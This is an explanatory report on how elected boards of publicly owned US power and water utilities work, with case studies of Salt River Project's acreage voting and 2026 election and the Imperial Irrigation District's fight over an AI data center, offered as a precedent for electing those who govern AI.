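# Elected boards of publicly owned utilities as a precedent for citizen-elected AI governance

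## How elected utility boards work

Some people propose that citizens should elect those who control frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. American voters already elect the boards of publicly owned electricity and water utilities, which run complicated technical infrastructure. Such boards have built nuclear plants and borrowed billions of dollars, and several are now setting the terms on which AI data centers get power.

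Public power is electricity service owned by a local government or public district rather than by investors or a customer cooperative. *Public Power Governance Survey* (Buttel, 2025), a report from the industry's trade body, the American Public Power Association, states that about 2,000 American towns and cities have public power and that it serves some 55 million people. The median utility has only 2,000 customers, according to *Board Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), the papers for a board study session at Salt River Project, a very large Arizona utility. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power serves more than 1.4 million customers.

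### Who owns the utility and who governs it

A municipal utility belongs to a city. The city council may run it directly or leave it to a separate utility board. The mayor or the council usually appoints that board, but in some cities the voters elect it. A public power district (called a "public utility district" in Washington State) is a local government, separate from city government, that exists only to run a utility. Its voters nearly always elect its board. Irrigation districts in Arizona and California, which began by delivering water to farms, sometimes sell electricity as well, and they also have elected boards. All of these districts are types of special district, the American term for a local government with one function.

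Water utilities are organized in much the same ways. A city water department supplies most large cities, and elsewhere a special district with its own board often supplies the water. Municipal governments often provide both services, as they did in 213 of the 284 places that answered Buttel's questionnaire.

The American Public Power Association sent that questionnaire to about 1,900 utilities between February and April 2025. Among those that replied, city councils governed 57 percent, appointed boards 28 percent and elected boards 11 percent. Another 1 percent had a hybrid board, with both elected and appointed members, and the rest had less common arrangements. The proportions were similar in the association's previous survey, the *Public Power Governance Survey* (2021), with city councils at 54 percent, appointed boards at 34 percent and elected boards at 12 percent.

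Only 15 percent of the utilities replied, and they were self-selected, so these figures may not be representative. The findings on elected boards come from just 32 utilities, 11 percent of the 284, so a single utility can shift a percentage by three points. The association also lobbies for public power. That matters less for facts such as term length than it would for opinions about performance, but nobody outside the industry has checked the answers.

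The 11 percent figure also understates elected boards' share of the industry, because the survey gives a village system the same weight as a metropolitan one. City councils governed 93 percent of respondents with fewer than 1,000 customers, and elected boards governed 2 percent. Delia Patterson, who spoke at the Arizona study session, sorted the 29 members of the Large Public Power Council, an association of the biggest systems, by how they are governed. She listed nine with independent elected boards, including the utilities of Sacramento and Omaha, and seven with independent appointed boards.

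The preference for appointed boards is partly historical. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency created by Congress in 1933, sold electricity to city utilities across the South and insisted that mayors and other local officials appoint those utilities' boards. It feared that elected boards would bring "political entanglements", and it helped defeat an attempt to put Nashville's system under one. *Grassroots Democracies?*, a draft book chapter on how democratic public and cooperative utilities have been in practice, describes the episode.

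### Elections and terms

In most public power districts, any registered voter who lives in the territory may vote, and directors represent either a ward or the whole district. Some western water and irrigation districts instead use acreage voting, which gives landowners votes in proportion to the land they own.

Party labels are rare in these elections. Every independent board that answered Buttel's question about elections said its own were nonpartisan. Sixty percent of the elected boards have terms of three or four years, and most of the rest have longer terms, in a few cases seven years or more. Only 6 percent of elected boards have term limits, compared with 28 percent of appointed boards. A director who keeps winning can therefore usually stay for decades, which can give a part-time board expertise but can also leave it short of new ideas.

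Not all customers can vote. Sixty percent of the municipal utilities in the survey serve some people outside the city limits, and these people make up more than a fifth of all customers at about a quarter of those utilities. Only 7 percent of the utilities with outside customers give them a representative on the governing body, while 25 percent charge them separate rates. This is mostly a problem for city-run systems, because a district can draw its boundary around the people it serves, though not every district has done so.

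It matters a good deal who writes the election rules. Nebraska's legislature wrote them for its public power districts. *Grassroots Democracies?* describes a statute that puts board candidates on the same nonpartisan ballot as candidates for other public offices, caps terms at six years and gives the Secretary of State oversight of the process. Electric cooperatives are not public power, because they are private bodies that belong to their members. Members are supposed to elect the directors, but the model law behind many cooperatives left the procedure largely to each one's bylaws. At Black Warrior, a cooperative in Alabama, the annual meeting failed to reach a quorum year after year, and the board went more than 60 years without an election, filling its own seats. At Rappahannock in Virginia, the board collects members' proxies, including blank ones. In 2021 a challenger there won 3,613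 votes from members, more than twice the runner-up's total, but lost because the board cast 6,049 proxy votes for the candidate who had come third.

### What the board decides and what the manager does

The board hires a chief executive, usually called the general manager, who runs the utility. Steve VanderMeer describes the standard arrangement in the association's *Policymakers Handbook* (2020), which Salt River Project reprinted for its directors. At most utilities, the general manager is the only employee the board directly controls. Directors have authority only through a majority vote of the whole board. The board is meant to set the utility's goals and give the manager wide latitude in how to meet them.

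Buttel asked who has the final say over eight kinds of decision. These are the percentages of utilities at which the board itself has it:

| Decision | Elected boards (about 32) | Appointed boards (about 79) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility budget | 88 | 77 |
| Retail electric rates | 84 | 73 |
| Contracts to buy power | 75 | 75 |
| Long-term bonds | 72 | 44 |
| Salaries of key officials | 50 | 62 |
| Eminent domain (taking private land) | 45 | 51 |
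| Financial investments | 35 | 57 |
| Hiring and firing staff | 3 | 14 |

The sample includes so few elected boards that the gap on rates could easily be chance, but the gap on bonds probably isn't. Elected boards can more often issue bonds on their own authority, where an appointed board would need the city council's approval. However, they seem to have less control over management. At 55 percent of the 20 elected-board utilities with revenue of $10 million or more, the general manager makes the final decision on key officials' salaries. Among elected-board utilities, 72 percent would need a referendum to sell the system, and 20 percent need one to issue revenue bonds.

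Serving on an elected utility board is a part-time job. The median elected board meets 12 times a year. Four in five of these boards pay their members, at a median of $475 a meeting, compared with $150 for all the governing bodies that Buttel surveyed. At $475 a meeting, a member earns $5,700 for 12 meetings, which is decent pay for an evening a month but far below a full-time salary.

Board members receive little training. Of all the utilities in the survey, 44 percent give new board members an orientation, compared with 56 percent of those with elected boards. Utility or city staff provide the orientation in 42 percent of cases, the general manager in 18 percent, and an outside association in 16 percent, so directors who receive one mostly learn the business from the people they are supposed to supervise. Seventy percent of governing bodies set aside no time for further training. The few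 elected boards that do spend a median of 22 hours a year on it, based on the ten that gave a figure.

Directors still depend on staff after the orientation. VanderMeer writes that most boards rely heavily on the chief executive and staff for concise information on most issues, and he warns long-serving managers against the temptation to walk inexperienced directors through policy decisions. More than one manager, he reports, has complained that the board will spend twice as long debating a new truck as approving a power contract worth millions. This is plausible, since every director is likely to have an opinion about a truck, while the contract may depend on a forecast of gas prices that only the staff have studied.

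Under a 2012 Salt River Project resolution, the board oversees the business and its long-term strategy, while the general manager runs daily operations and gives directors the "material updates" they need. A director who wants information should go first to the elected president, then to the general manager and his immediate staff, and should respect the organization chart when contacting other managers. Individual directors generally do not speak for the utility, though they may tell voters where they stand. Such rules are sensible because engineers cannot work for a dozen bosses who contradict one another, but they also mean that nearly everything a director hears has passed through a couple of senior people.

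Conventional advice on good governance is also hard to reconcile with elections. VanderMeer tells directors who lose a vote to support the result and not undermine it in public, and a consultant at the Arizona session told the board to support management and avoid an adversarial relationship. But people often run for these boards because they object to something. VanderMeer gives the example of a resident who is furious that the utility plans an operations center next to her land, and who wins a seat by promising to kill the project. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether she may vote on it or whether her interest in the value of her property disqualifies her.

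### The regulators above the board

An investor-owned utility needs a state commission's permission to raise its rates. Most publicly owned utilities do not, and *Grassroots Democracies?* gives the usual justification, that the community already controls them. The election (or the council's appointment) replaces the regulator. If hardly anyone votes, or the incumbents run unopposed, customers have neither a regulator nor an effective election.

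The exemption does not apply everywhere. VanderMeer lists six states that regulate public power (Indiana, Maine, Maryland, Rhode Island, Vermont and Wisconsin) and says that commissions have some oversight in about a dozen others. The Tennessee Valley Authority sets or reviews the retail rates of the local utilities that buy from it. Lenders also put pressure on boards, because they charge more when a utility has a poor credit rating. Rating agencies judge how readily a board will raise rates when it has to, how far politics affects its decisions and what its members know about finance and management.

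Elected boards must follow safety rules set by regulators whom voters do not elect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, licenses every commercial reactor and can order any of them to shut down, whoever owns it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards that keep the high-voltage grid from collapsing, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Publicly owned utilities must comply with these standards like everyone else. The Environmental Protection Agency limits contaminants in drinking water, and in nearly every state a state agency enforces those limits.

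American law leaves utility voters mostly with decisions about money and priorities, such as how much to charge, whom to charge, what to build and how fast to give up coal. An elected board can decide to build a reactor, borrow for it or close it, but it can't decide that the reactor is safe enough to run. A board can ruin a utility with the decisions it does make, but other authorities have already set the minimum standards for the most dangerous parts of the business.

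### The duty to serve, and very large customers

A utility with a monopoly also has an obligation to serve, the legal duty to supply every eligible customer in its territory. Customers cannot go to a competitor, so the utility may not turn them away for being unprofitable or unpopular. The duty is clear for homes and small businesses, but states differ on how far it extends to a new customer that wants as much power as a city, such as a large data center. A board that dislikes data centers usually can't simply refuse to connect one, though the utility can generally require it to wait for new lines or pay toward them.

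The board can set the terms for very large electricity users through a large-load tariff, which is a special set of prices and conditions. The tariff typically requires the customer to sign a contract lasting many years, pay a minimum monthly bill whether or not it uses the power, pay up front for substations and lines, and provide collateral or agree to an exit fee in case it leaves early. Some tariffs let the utility cut the customer's supply when the grid is short of power.

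Suppose a utility borrows $300 million over 30 years to serve one data center, and the data center closes after six. Without a minimum bill or an exit fee, households and shops spend the next 24 years paying off equipment that nobody needs. With strict terms, the company or its collateral covers most of the debt. But if the terms are too strict, the company may go to another utility, and the first utility loses revenue that could have held down everybody's rates. Elected boards usually have the final say over both retail rates and power contracts, so directors who meet about once a month must settle these terms with a customer that has far more lawyers and engineers than they do.

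### Four questions for every board

The same four questions apply to each utility below: who votes, what the directors know, who captures the board, and what service customers receive.

How many eligible voters take part depends on whether the board election shares a ballot with bigger races or is held on a day of its own. Even on a shared ballot, some voters leave the board contest blank, and their share is called roll-off. Researchers have measured both turnout and roll-off across many districts. A director need not be an engineer, but must be able to tell when the staff's forecast is wrong, or at least find someone independent who can.

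Capture here means that a public body's own staff, a large customer or an organized interest controls it in practice, rather than the public. It can happen without a crime or even bad faith. Pedernales, a Texas cooperative, is an extreme example of capture from inside. From 1976 to 2007 the board picked the nominating committee that decided who could appear on the ballot, and one general manager ran the business for more than 30 years. The board's president, who received $1 million between 2001 and 2007, admitted that he knew little about how the cooperative worked.

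Appointed boards can also govern badly. In Jacksonville, Florida, the mayor replaced the entire appointed board of the city's utility, and in 2018 the new board hired an acquaintance of his with no experience in the power sector as chief executive. *Grassroots Democracies?* reports that the new chief executive and his colleagues then planned, largely in secret, to sell the utility, with a bonus scheme that would have paid them millions of dollars if the sale went through. The board approved the scheme. The elected city council investigated and brought the plan down.

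Service is the hardest of the four to judge. The obvious measures are rates, outages, debt and bond rating, but public utilities have advantages unrelated to how they choose their directors. They can borrow tax-free, and many of them buy cheap hydroelectric power, so a low bill in a town beside a federal dam is weak evidence of a good board. VanderMeer advises a utility to compare itself mainly with its own past, because utilities report their figures in different ways. This comparison also suits outsiders, since the effects of a board's decisions are easiest to see in what changed afterward.

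## Salt River Project: votes by the acre and votes by the person

Salt River Project (SRP) supplies electricity to about 1.2 million customers in and around Phoenix and water to about 2.5 million people, according to SRP (2026). Only landowners can vote for its leaders. Most contests allot votes by acreage, but a few give every landowner one vote. On April 7, 2026, SRP used both methods in the same election, and different sides won. The new board has since asked whether it can stop connecting AI data centers, and its lawyer answered that it probably can't.

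### Land pledged for a dam

In 1903, landowners around Phoenix wanted a dam on the Salt River. The federal government lent the money, and the landowners pledged their land as collateral. They formed the Salt River Valley Water Users' Association to run the project and gave themselves one vote for every acre (Mother Jones, 2026). This was a reasonable rule for a farmers' company, because someone who had pledged 200 acres stood to lose ten times as much as a neighbor who had pledged 20.

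The association, still a private corporation, delivers the water. The Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District, a public body that dates from 1937, sells the electricity. Each has an elected board and an elected council. The district's board sets electricity prices, approves the budget and makes policy, while its 30-member council amends the bylaws, fills vacancies and approves revenue bonds.

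Phoenix has grown over most of the farmland, but votes still depend on acreage. The owner of 20 acres has 20 votes, the owner of a half-acre lot has half a vote, and many condominium owners have a hundredth of a vote. The exceptions are the four of 14 district board seats that represent the whole district, for which every landowner has one vote.

Renters cannot vote. Companies cannot either, because only individuals and trusts qualify, so Target has no votes for the land under its stores. Many customers live outside the old water boundary and cannot vote even if they own their homes. The eligibility rules that SRP (2026) published before the election also require district voters to live in Arizona and be registered to vote there. The association does not have that requirement.

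Large landowners have sold farms to developers, business parks and data centers. Companies cannot vote the land they own, so ordinary homeowners hold a growing share of the remaining votes.

SRP's managers defended the voting system at a governance committee meeting in October 2023, whose minutes appear in SRP's *District Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Michael O'Connor, the chief legal executive, said its designers had based it on the land pledged as collateral and the water rights attached to it. Jim Pratt, the general manager, said customers outside the boundary pay the same prices and get the same service as those inside. SRP also set up an advisory panel in 2019 for residential customers outside the boundary. Later in the meeting, the committee discussed voter eligibility with its lawyers in closed session for about half an hour.

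Equal prices keep the voters from charging outsiders more than they charge themselves. But a landowner who receives irrigation water may want to spend electricity revenue differently from a tenant who only buys power, and the tenant has no vote on how it is spent.

### Ball v. James

That conflict reached the Supreme Court in *Ball v. James* (1981). The Court had ruled in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) that state legislative districts must have roughly equal populations, so that each person's vote carries about the same weight. It later applied the principle to local governments with general powers. In 1973, it made an exception for a California water storage district in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District*. The district did little except supply water to farms, and the landowners bore the cost, so the Court let California limit the vote to landowners.

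Phoenix-area residents who owned no land, or less than an acre, argued that SRP's power district did far too much to qualify for this exception. The trial court ruled against them, the appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld acreage voting five to four.

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, noted that the district couldn't levy general property or sales taxes, pass laws governing people's conduct, run schools, or maintain streets. It stored and delivered water. Stewart regarded its electricity sales as incidental to the water business they helped finance, and he did not think supplying electricity was a traditional function of government. In his view, the residents who bought power were much like the customers of any business and had no constitutional right to elect its directors.

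Because the district fell within the exception, Arizona needed only to show that acreage voting was reasonably related to the district's purpose, an easy test to pass. Stewart found that it was, because only landowners faced liens on their land and taxes based on acreage, and they would probably never have accepted those burdens without control of the district. Justice Lewis Powell agreed and added that the Arizona legislature, which all the state's voters elect, could change the system.

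Justice Byron White, writing for the four dissenters, argued that electricity was a major part of the district's business. The district sold it to hundreds of thousands of people, whose payments subsidized the landowners' water. Unlike an ordinary business, the district could also take private land and borrow tax-free, as a government can. White relied on *Cipriano v. City of Houma* (1969), in which the Court had struck down a Louisiana law that let only property taxpayers vote on bonds for a city's utilities. Everyone who used those utilities would help pay off the bonds through rates, and so had a stake in the vote. White saw no good reason to treat SRP's customers differently.

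White seems to have the better argument about electricity. A shopper who dislikes a store can go to another, whereas an SRP customer who wants a different electric company has to move. Stewart's point about collateral also applies better to the landowners of 1903 than to a utility that issues bonds backed by its electricity revenue.

Powell's point is harder to answer, because the legislature can change the rule. SRP itself is unlikely to ask it to. Pratt told the committee in 2023 that changing voter eligibility would require new state law and an amendment to the association's articles, and that any recommendation to change it would need the approval of all four governing bodies. Acreage voting fills most or all of the seats on each body.

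### The results of April 7, 2026

Two slates competed for the district board. The "clean energy" slate held six of the 14 seats and wanted SRP to meet growing demand with more solar, wind and batteries. It thought the utility's nine existing gas plants were enough to supply reliable power during the transition. Its business-backed opponents supported converting coal units to gas and building new gas turbines, and warned of shortages without them. Members of the clean energy slate also thought the existing majority was too eager to raise rates and embrace data centers.

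The final vote totals come from the official canvass in SRP's *District Council Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Unopposed incumbents from the business-backed side won two more seats, in divisions 2 and 10.

| Office | Unit | Clean energy candidate | Opponents | Clean energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Acres | Kennedy, 4,019.00 | Dobson, 5,441.55 | 42.5% |
| Vice president | Acres | Clowes, 3,550.81 | Paceley, 4,567.88; Woods, 1,309.42 | 37.7% |
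| At-large seat 12 | People | O'Brien, 23,496 | R. Kennedy, 12,251 | 65.7% |
| At-large seat 14 | People | Mohr-Almeida, 23,165 | Cooper, 12,581 | 64.8% |
| Division 4 | Acres | Conchas, 77.26 | Williams, 53.48 | 59.1% |
| Division 6 | Acres | Clark, 783.45 | Vanderwey, 529.60 | 59.7% |
| Division 8 | Acres | Harlan, 902.92 | Mullins, 702.05 | 56.3% |

The clean energy slate won about 65 percent of the vote in the races SRP counted by person across the whole district, and 42 percent or less in those it counted by acre. Not Our Water's *Acres flipped the only races Clean Energy lost* (2026), an anonymous campaign page against acreage voting, treats this as proof that the counting rule decided the presidency. It may have, but each race had different candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

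Christopher Dobson, the sitting vice president, won the presidency. He had served the district for 20 years. In the Arizona Capitol Times article *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short*, an advocate for the solar industry described him as a moderate who had developed wind projects on his own land. He defeated Sandra Kennedy, a sitting board member and former Democratic member of the state utility commission. Incumbents Krista O'Brien and Kathy Mohr-Almeida won the two at-large seats. Some landowners could reasonably have voted for both Dobson and O'Brien.

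By Not Our Water's count, the tenth of voters with the most land cast 47 percent of the acre-votes. Kennedy won 65 percent of voters but 42 percent of acre-votes. If nobody split a ticket, and acreage made no difference to how people voted within that tenth or among everyone else, a rough calculation has the largest landowners favoring Dobson by about nine to one and everyone else favoring Kennedy by about 71 to 29. That could happen where many big landowners come from farming families, but it's lopsided enough to suggest that Dobson also won over some owners of small lots.

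The clean energy slate won all three division seats it contested, despite acreage voting. The same solar advocate thought the slate's opponents had spent too much effort on the district-wide races, while the clean energy candidates concentrated on divisions 4, 6 and 8.

### How many people could have voted

SRP counted 37,367 ballots, the most in its history and nearly five times the roughly 7,500 of 2024. The share of eligible people who voted is harder to establish. Corporate Secretary John Felty reported turnout as 9,534.03 of 86,549.45 eligible acres, or 11 percent. SRP mailed 56,127 ballots, but more people than that were eligible. Mother Jones puts the number of landowners in division 4 alone at about 57,000, so the total for all ten divisions must be in the hundreds of thousands.

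Not Our Water counts 666,183 voter records, which would mean that 5.6 percent of eligible people voted. The page also counts about 43,900 returned ballots, several thousand more than the official total, so its data can't be quite right. Dividing the eligible acreage by the average acreage per ballot, about a quarter of an acre, gives some 340,000 eligible people and a turnout of 11 percent. But people with small lots seem to vote less often, so this estimate of eligible people is probably too low. Turnout among eligible people was therefore probably between 6 and 11 percent in this election, the busiest SRP has ever held.

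In division 4, Lupe Conchas beat the incumbent, Leslie Williams, by fewer than 24 acres. The division has about 7,000 acres of eligible land, and landowners cast votes for less than 2 percent of it. About 200 people with average holdings there would own 24 acres in total. Four years earlier, SRP's *2022 Official Election Results Summary* (2022) reported 12.90 acre-votes for the division's leading council candidate, so one owner of 13 acres could have matched all of his supporters combined. Williams lost his seat on the power board but on the same day kept his seat on the association's board for the same area.

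### Who paid for the campaign

Turning Point Action is the campaigning arm of Turning Point USA, a conservative group better known for mobilizing young voters. It began its drive to turn out SRP voters in the summer of 2025 and sent hundreds of volunteers to help the business-backed slate. A pro-business group spent $500,000 on the same side. Construction firms and data center developers also backed the slate's candidates for president and vice president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Renewable energy advocates make gains*.

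Kennedy told Axios that the clean energy slate had support from Jane Fonda's climate PAC, the Democratic women's group Arizona List and the labor group Worker Power (*Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election*, 2026). The slate's supporters had expected their opponents to outspend them ten to one, though campaigns have a reason to describe themselves as underdogs. Plautz (2026) writes in *Turning Point turbocharged this Arizona utility race* that Google and the power company NextEra Energy were also involved, but doesn't give amounts or say which candidates they helped.

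Data center developers had a direct interest in the result, because the board sets the prices they will pay and the collateral they will have to post. Their side won the two highest offices but lost five of the seven board seats. Chuck Coughlin, an independent political consultant, thought that Turning Point had itself become the issue and brought out its opponents, including many people who had never voted in an SRP election. In Mesa Legend's *SRP election saw high turnout, Turning Point loses majority*, one first-time voter said she didn't think Turning Point should be involved in utilities at all.

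*Salt River Project customers pay to support political work* (Chase, 2026) reports that customers pay at least $500,000 a year to administer SRP's political action committee. The article was written for the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that campaigns against utilities' political spending. The figure covers administration and is not evidence that the committee helped any candidate for SRP's board, but it does mean that renters help pay for the political work of a utility whose leaders they cannot elect.

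### What eight votes out of 14 are worth

The clean energy slate now has eight directors to its opponents' six, the first such majority in SRP's history. But the roll call in SRP's *District Board Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) lists the president and vice president separately from the 14 directors. Under SRP's rules, the president may also vote on everything, while the vice president normally votes only as a stand-in. A party-line vote would therefore be 8 to 7. If one member of the majority were absent, the vote would be tied, and if one defected, the majority would lose.

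Turning Point called the election a win because Dobson would control the board's agenda, but the board's rules of procedure limit that control. Any two directors can put an item on the next agenda by writing to the corporate secretary. A relevant committee normally has to discuss the item first, and a committee can take up an item outside its usual business only with the president's consent. Dobson can set the default agenda and slow the majority down, but he can't block a subject for long if the majority's eight directors insist on discussing it.

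The majority can set electricity prices, approve budgets and choose what to build, but it can't issue revenue bonds without the council. The business-backed side still controls the association's board, and therefore the water business. Kennedy wants everybody who pays a bill to have a vote, but eight directors on one of four governing bodies can't make that change alone. They could more easily let the public speak at board meetings. Under its rules, the board typically doesn't accept public comments, so a renter who can't vote usually can't address the directors either. The governance committee discussed possible changes to this rule in June 2026.

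Gas was the main issue of the campaign, and the new majority does not seem to have blocked new gas generation. Walton (2026), in *SRP to propose up to 1.7-GW mixed-resource project to its board*, reported in July that SRP planned to ask the board in September to approve a plant south of Phoenix with 600 megawatts (MW) of solar, 400 MW of batteries and up to 675 MW of gas. By November 19, state regulators had approved what appears to be the same plant over the Sierra Club's objections, according to *Regulators approve SRP power plant that includes natural gas generators* (2026), from the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ. The board had presumably approved it too, since SRP would hardly have taken the plant to the regulators otherwise. The directors may have accepted the gas in return for the solar and batteries, or decided they had little choice given demand.

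The majority may not last long. Voters will fill seven of the 14 seats on April 4, 2028, while Dobson's term runs until 2030.

### The data center moratorium

SRP needs much more power. On July 24, 2026, its customers used a record 9,072 MW, about 91 percent of what its power sources could supply. That left a reserve of around 10 percent, well below its 16 percent target. SRP was also preparing to serve ten new data centers that would eventually need about 2,000 MW, according to KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up as data center boom* (2026).

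On November 2 the board asked its staff what it could do to limit new agreements with data centers. According to KJZZ's *SRP board members weighing benefits of data center moratorium*, O'Brien had heard in one staff presentation that SRP planned to grow by 4,700 MW by 2035, and in another that data centers would take 3,000 MW of that. She asked whether both figures were right, which would give data centers 64 percent of the growth. O'Connor, the chief legal executive, thought it plausible, and another director recalled the same numbers from a September committee meeting. This share was probably the most important fact about the utility's next decade, but an elected director had to work it out herself from two separate presentations.

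O'Connor told the directors that they probably could not impose a moratorium, because state law obliges SRP to serve customers. He acknowledged exceptions for safety. Mohr-Almeida then cited reports that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of eliminating humanity, and asked, "Is that not something that is a safety concern?"

O'Connor replied that SRP has a specific role under state law, and that some of these questions belong to the legislature or to local communities. He didn't deny that such reports exist. Figures like the one Mohr-Almeida cited are the personal estimates of researchers and executives, not measurements, but even a much better estimate wouldn't have changed his answer, because the law gives a power district no authority to judge what its customers do with their electricity.

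He was probably right about the law. A safety exception to a utility's duty to serve would ordinarily cover dangers such as faulty wiring, not the effects of a customer's products on the world. Still, the directors heard this from the utility's own lawyer, and no court has ruled on whether SRP could pause new connections for other reasons, such as a shortage of generating capacity. A pause would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, since developers could build the same data centers in another utility's territory. If the ten data centers already in the queue account for 2,000 of the 3,000 MW, a pause on new agreements would also come too late for most of the load.

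The board has more control over what data centers pay. Ken Clark, one of the directors who won in April, found it "very hard to believe" that other customers weren't paying some of the cost of plants that SRP would not have built without data centers. John Tucker, SRP's director of financial strategy, answered that the board had approved two new large-load tariffs the year before. SRP now collects up front the estimated cost of meeting 80 percent of a data center's peak demand, along with collateral for transmission lines. Some of these bills are $100 million or more. Tucker said that data centers pay more than it costs to serve them.

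Both men could be right. Collateral helps if a data center closes early, but it helps less if new plants cost more than old ones and raise the average price for everybody. To settle the question, the directors would need a study of what it costs to serve each class of customer, preferably by someone who doesn't work for SRP.

The board then went into a closed session. By early December, news reports showed no vote on a moratorium. The bodies to which O'Connor had referred the question were doing more. Pima County, around Tucson, had temporarily banned new data centers while it wrote stricter rules for them, according to KJZZ's *Communities across Arizona consider stronger rules for data center development* (2026). Democrats won control of the state government the day after SRP's meeting. *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* (Boan, 2026) reports that they intend to take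 up a statewide moratorium when the legislature convenes in January. SRP's renters were able to vote for the officials who will decide on it.

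## Imperial Irrigation District: a data center developer backs a candidate

In 2026 a developer spent $30,000 trying to elect his former spokesman to the board of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a public utility in southeastern California. The board would decide whether to supply the electricity he needed for an AI data center. Voters rejected the candidate by nearly two to one, and three months later the board adopted strict terms for customers as large as the data center.

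### Power, water and five directors

IID delivers electricity to more than 160,000 customers in the Imperial Valley and the Coachella Valley to its north, according to KPBS's *Candidate with ties to data center developer enters race*. It also controls the Imperial Valley's share of the Colorado River, the valley's only source of fresh water. TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* puts that share at 3.1 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

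Voters in each of the district's five divisions elect one director to a four-year term. Every registered voter has one vote, including renters, whom Salt River Project excludes. Customers in the Coachella Valley pay IID's rates but can't vote for its board.

Each division of the valley now elects its own director, but a candidate can win with a couple of thousand votes. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Final California Election Returns* recorded about 19,000 votes for each IID seat. Division 1 has only about 17,000 registered voters today, so the whole district must have voted on every seat then.

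### Farmers and the board

Control of this board mattered long before anyone proposed a data center, because farms use most of the valley's water. In 2013 IID adopted a plan for rationing water in years when demand exceeded supply. Michael Abatti, a farmer and former IID director, sued, claiming that the plan violated landowners' property right in the water. A trial judge largely agreed with him in 2017. If that ruling had stood, the board would have had little power to move water from farms to anyone else.

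In *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District* (2020), a California appeals court overturned most of the lower court's ruling. It held that the district owns the water rights in trust for its users, and that farmers are entitled to water service but not to a fixed quantity. The board may decide how to share the supply as long as it does so fairly. The court faulted the way the plan divided water between farms and other classes of user, but its decision left control of the water with whoever wins a majority of the board.

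IID was still appealing at the time of the 2018 election, and a board friendlier to the big growers could have dropped the appeal. The growers' candidates lost, according to Water News Network's *Imperial Irrigation District Elections*. Alex Cardenas, an El Centro city councilman, unseated Juanita Salas in Division 1 by 55 to 45 percent, with about 1,800 votes counted. In another division, the board's president, Jim Hanks, beat Raul Navarro by 52 to 48 percent, with fewer than 2,200 counted. A few hundred more votes for the growers' candidates could have changed both results.

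Farmers were among Cardenas's donors by 2026. They may have come to like him, or may simply want to be on good terms with whoever holds the seat.

### The developer's candidate

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing (IVCM) is a new company run by Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer with an office in Huntington Beach. It plans a $10 billion, 950,000-square-foot data center next to homes in the cities of Imperial and El Centro. The 330 MW complex could use nearly twice as much electricity as all of Imperial County used in 2024. IVCM hopes to lease it to Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

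KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster, did much of the reporting on what followed, and IVCM is suing it for defamation. The money and vote figures come mostly from official filings and counts, so they don't depend on whether KPBS has been fair to the company.

IVCM approached IID in late 2024 or early 2025. KPBS reporter Kori Suzuki told Victoria (2026), in *Imperial Valley's data center battle offers a glimpse of what could come*, that the district's first studies found the project could work but that some officials later raised concerns. IVCM alleges that IID's general manager, Jamie Asbury, delayed its studies in favor of a competitor's and told it to prepay more than $4 billion for 15 years of energy fees. IID's lawyer has said that many of IVCM's allegations are untrue.

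If the data center used 330 MW around the clock for 15 years, $4 billion would come to about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is cheap for California. Paying it all in advance would be much harder than paying over time, because the company would have to raise the money before it had a building or a tenant.

Rucci had some reason to complain about the process. A utility with an obligation to serve ought to judge an application by settled rules, but KPBS (2026) reported in January that IID had no plan yet for charging so large a customer. The board's chair, Karin Eugenio, had already published an editorial against the project while IVCM was still seeking power.

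The developer decided to back a candidate and said so openly. In March, Carlos Duran filed to run against Cardenas in Division 1. Duran was a local journalist and video creator who had issued statements for IVCM as its "Community Information Representative". His ballot designation was "Journalist", and he filed no candidate statement, according to Imperial County (2026). His first filings listed no income. KPBS's *Imperial Valley utility could decide fate of massive data center* (2026) reports that he later disclosed between $10,000 and $100,000 in income from IVCM.

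The board seat became more important in April, when the county's supervisors voted to combine several parcels of land for the project. County planners had said this was the only step they had any discretion over. IVCM still needed electricity, and Eugenio said the IID board would have to vote on any agreement to supply it.

Residents organized too. More than 100 people came to a town hall in El Centro on April 13, where candidates for the IID board handed out campaign signs and attendees signed petitions to recall two county supervisors. Francisco Leal, an organizer of the group NIMBY Imperial, had warned at a county meeting that the community would respond "at the ballot box", according to KPBS (2026).

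IVCM spent $30,000 on Duran. Suzuki reports in *Imperial County voters reject data center-backed candidate for water and power utility* that Cardenas raised about $20,000 from small donors, farmers and his own loans to the campaign.

### The vote on June 2

Three of the five seats were up for election, and the incumbents kept all three. The vote totals below come from Imperial County's *Election Summary Report* (2026), a partial count published the day after the election. The last column gives the share of ballots with no valid vote in the IID race, which closely approximates roll-off.

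| Division | Incumbent | Challenger | Registered voters | Ballots counted by June 3 | No valid vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardenas, 1,434 | Duran, 770 | 16,952 | 2,351 | 6% |
| 3 | Dockstader, 1,910 | none | 16,167 | 2,262 | 16% |
| 5 | Eugenio, 1,539 | Rodriguez, 1,043 | 20,663 | 2,775 | 7% |

By June 5, Cardenas had more than 1,700 votes to about 900 for Duran. Cardenas and Eugenio won, and the county had certified the results by June 30 (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County releases primary election results*).

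The final totals must have been much higher than these early ones, because the county's count in its congressional race doubled from 11,790 votes on June 3 to 23,570 by June 9, according to the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 25* (2026). If the Division 1 count grew at the same rate, about 4,700 people voted there, or 28 percent of those registered, and roughly 4,400 of them voted for either Cardenas or Duran. If the early vote shares held, Cardenas would have won by about 1,300 votes. Four years earlier, he beat Andrew Arevalo by 59 votes, 1,952 to 1,893, according to KXO Radio's *Vote count is officially over* (2022).

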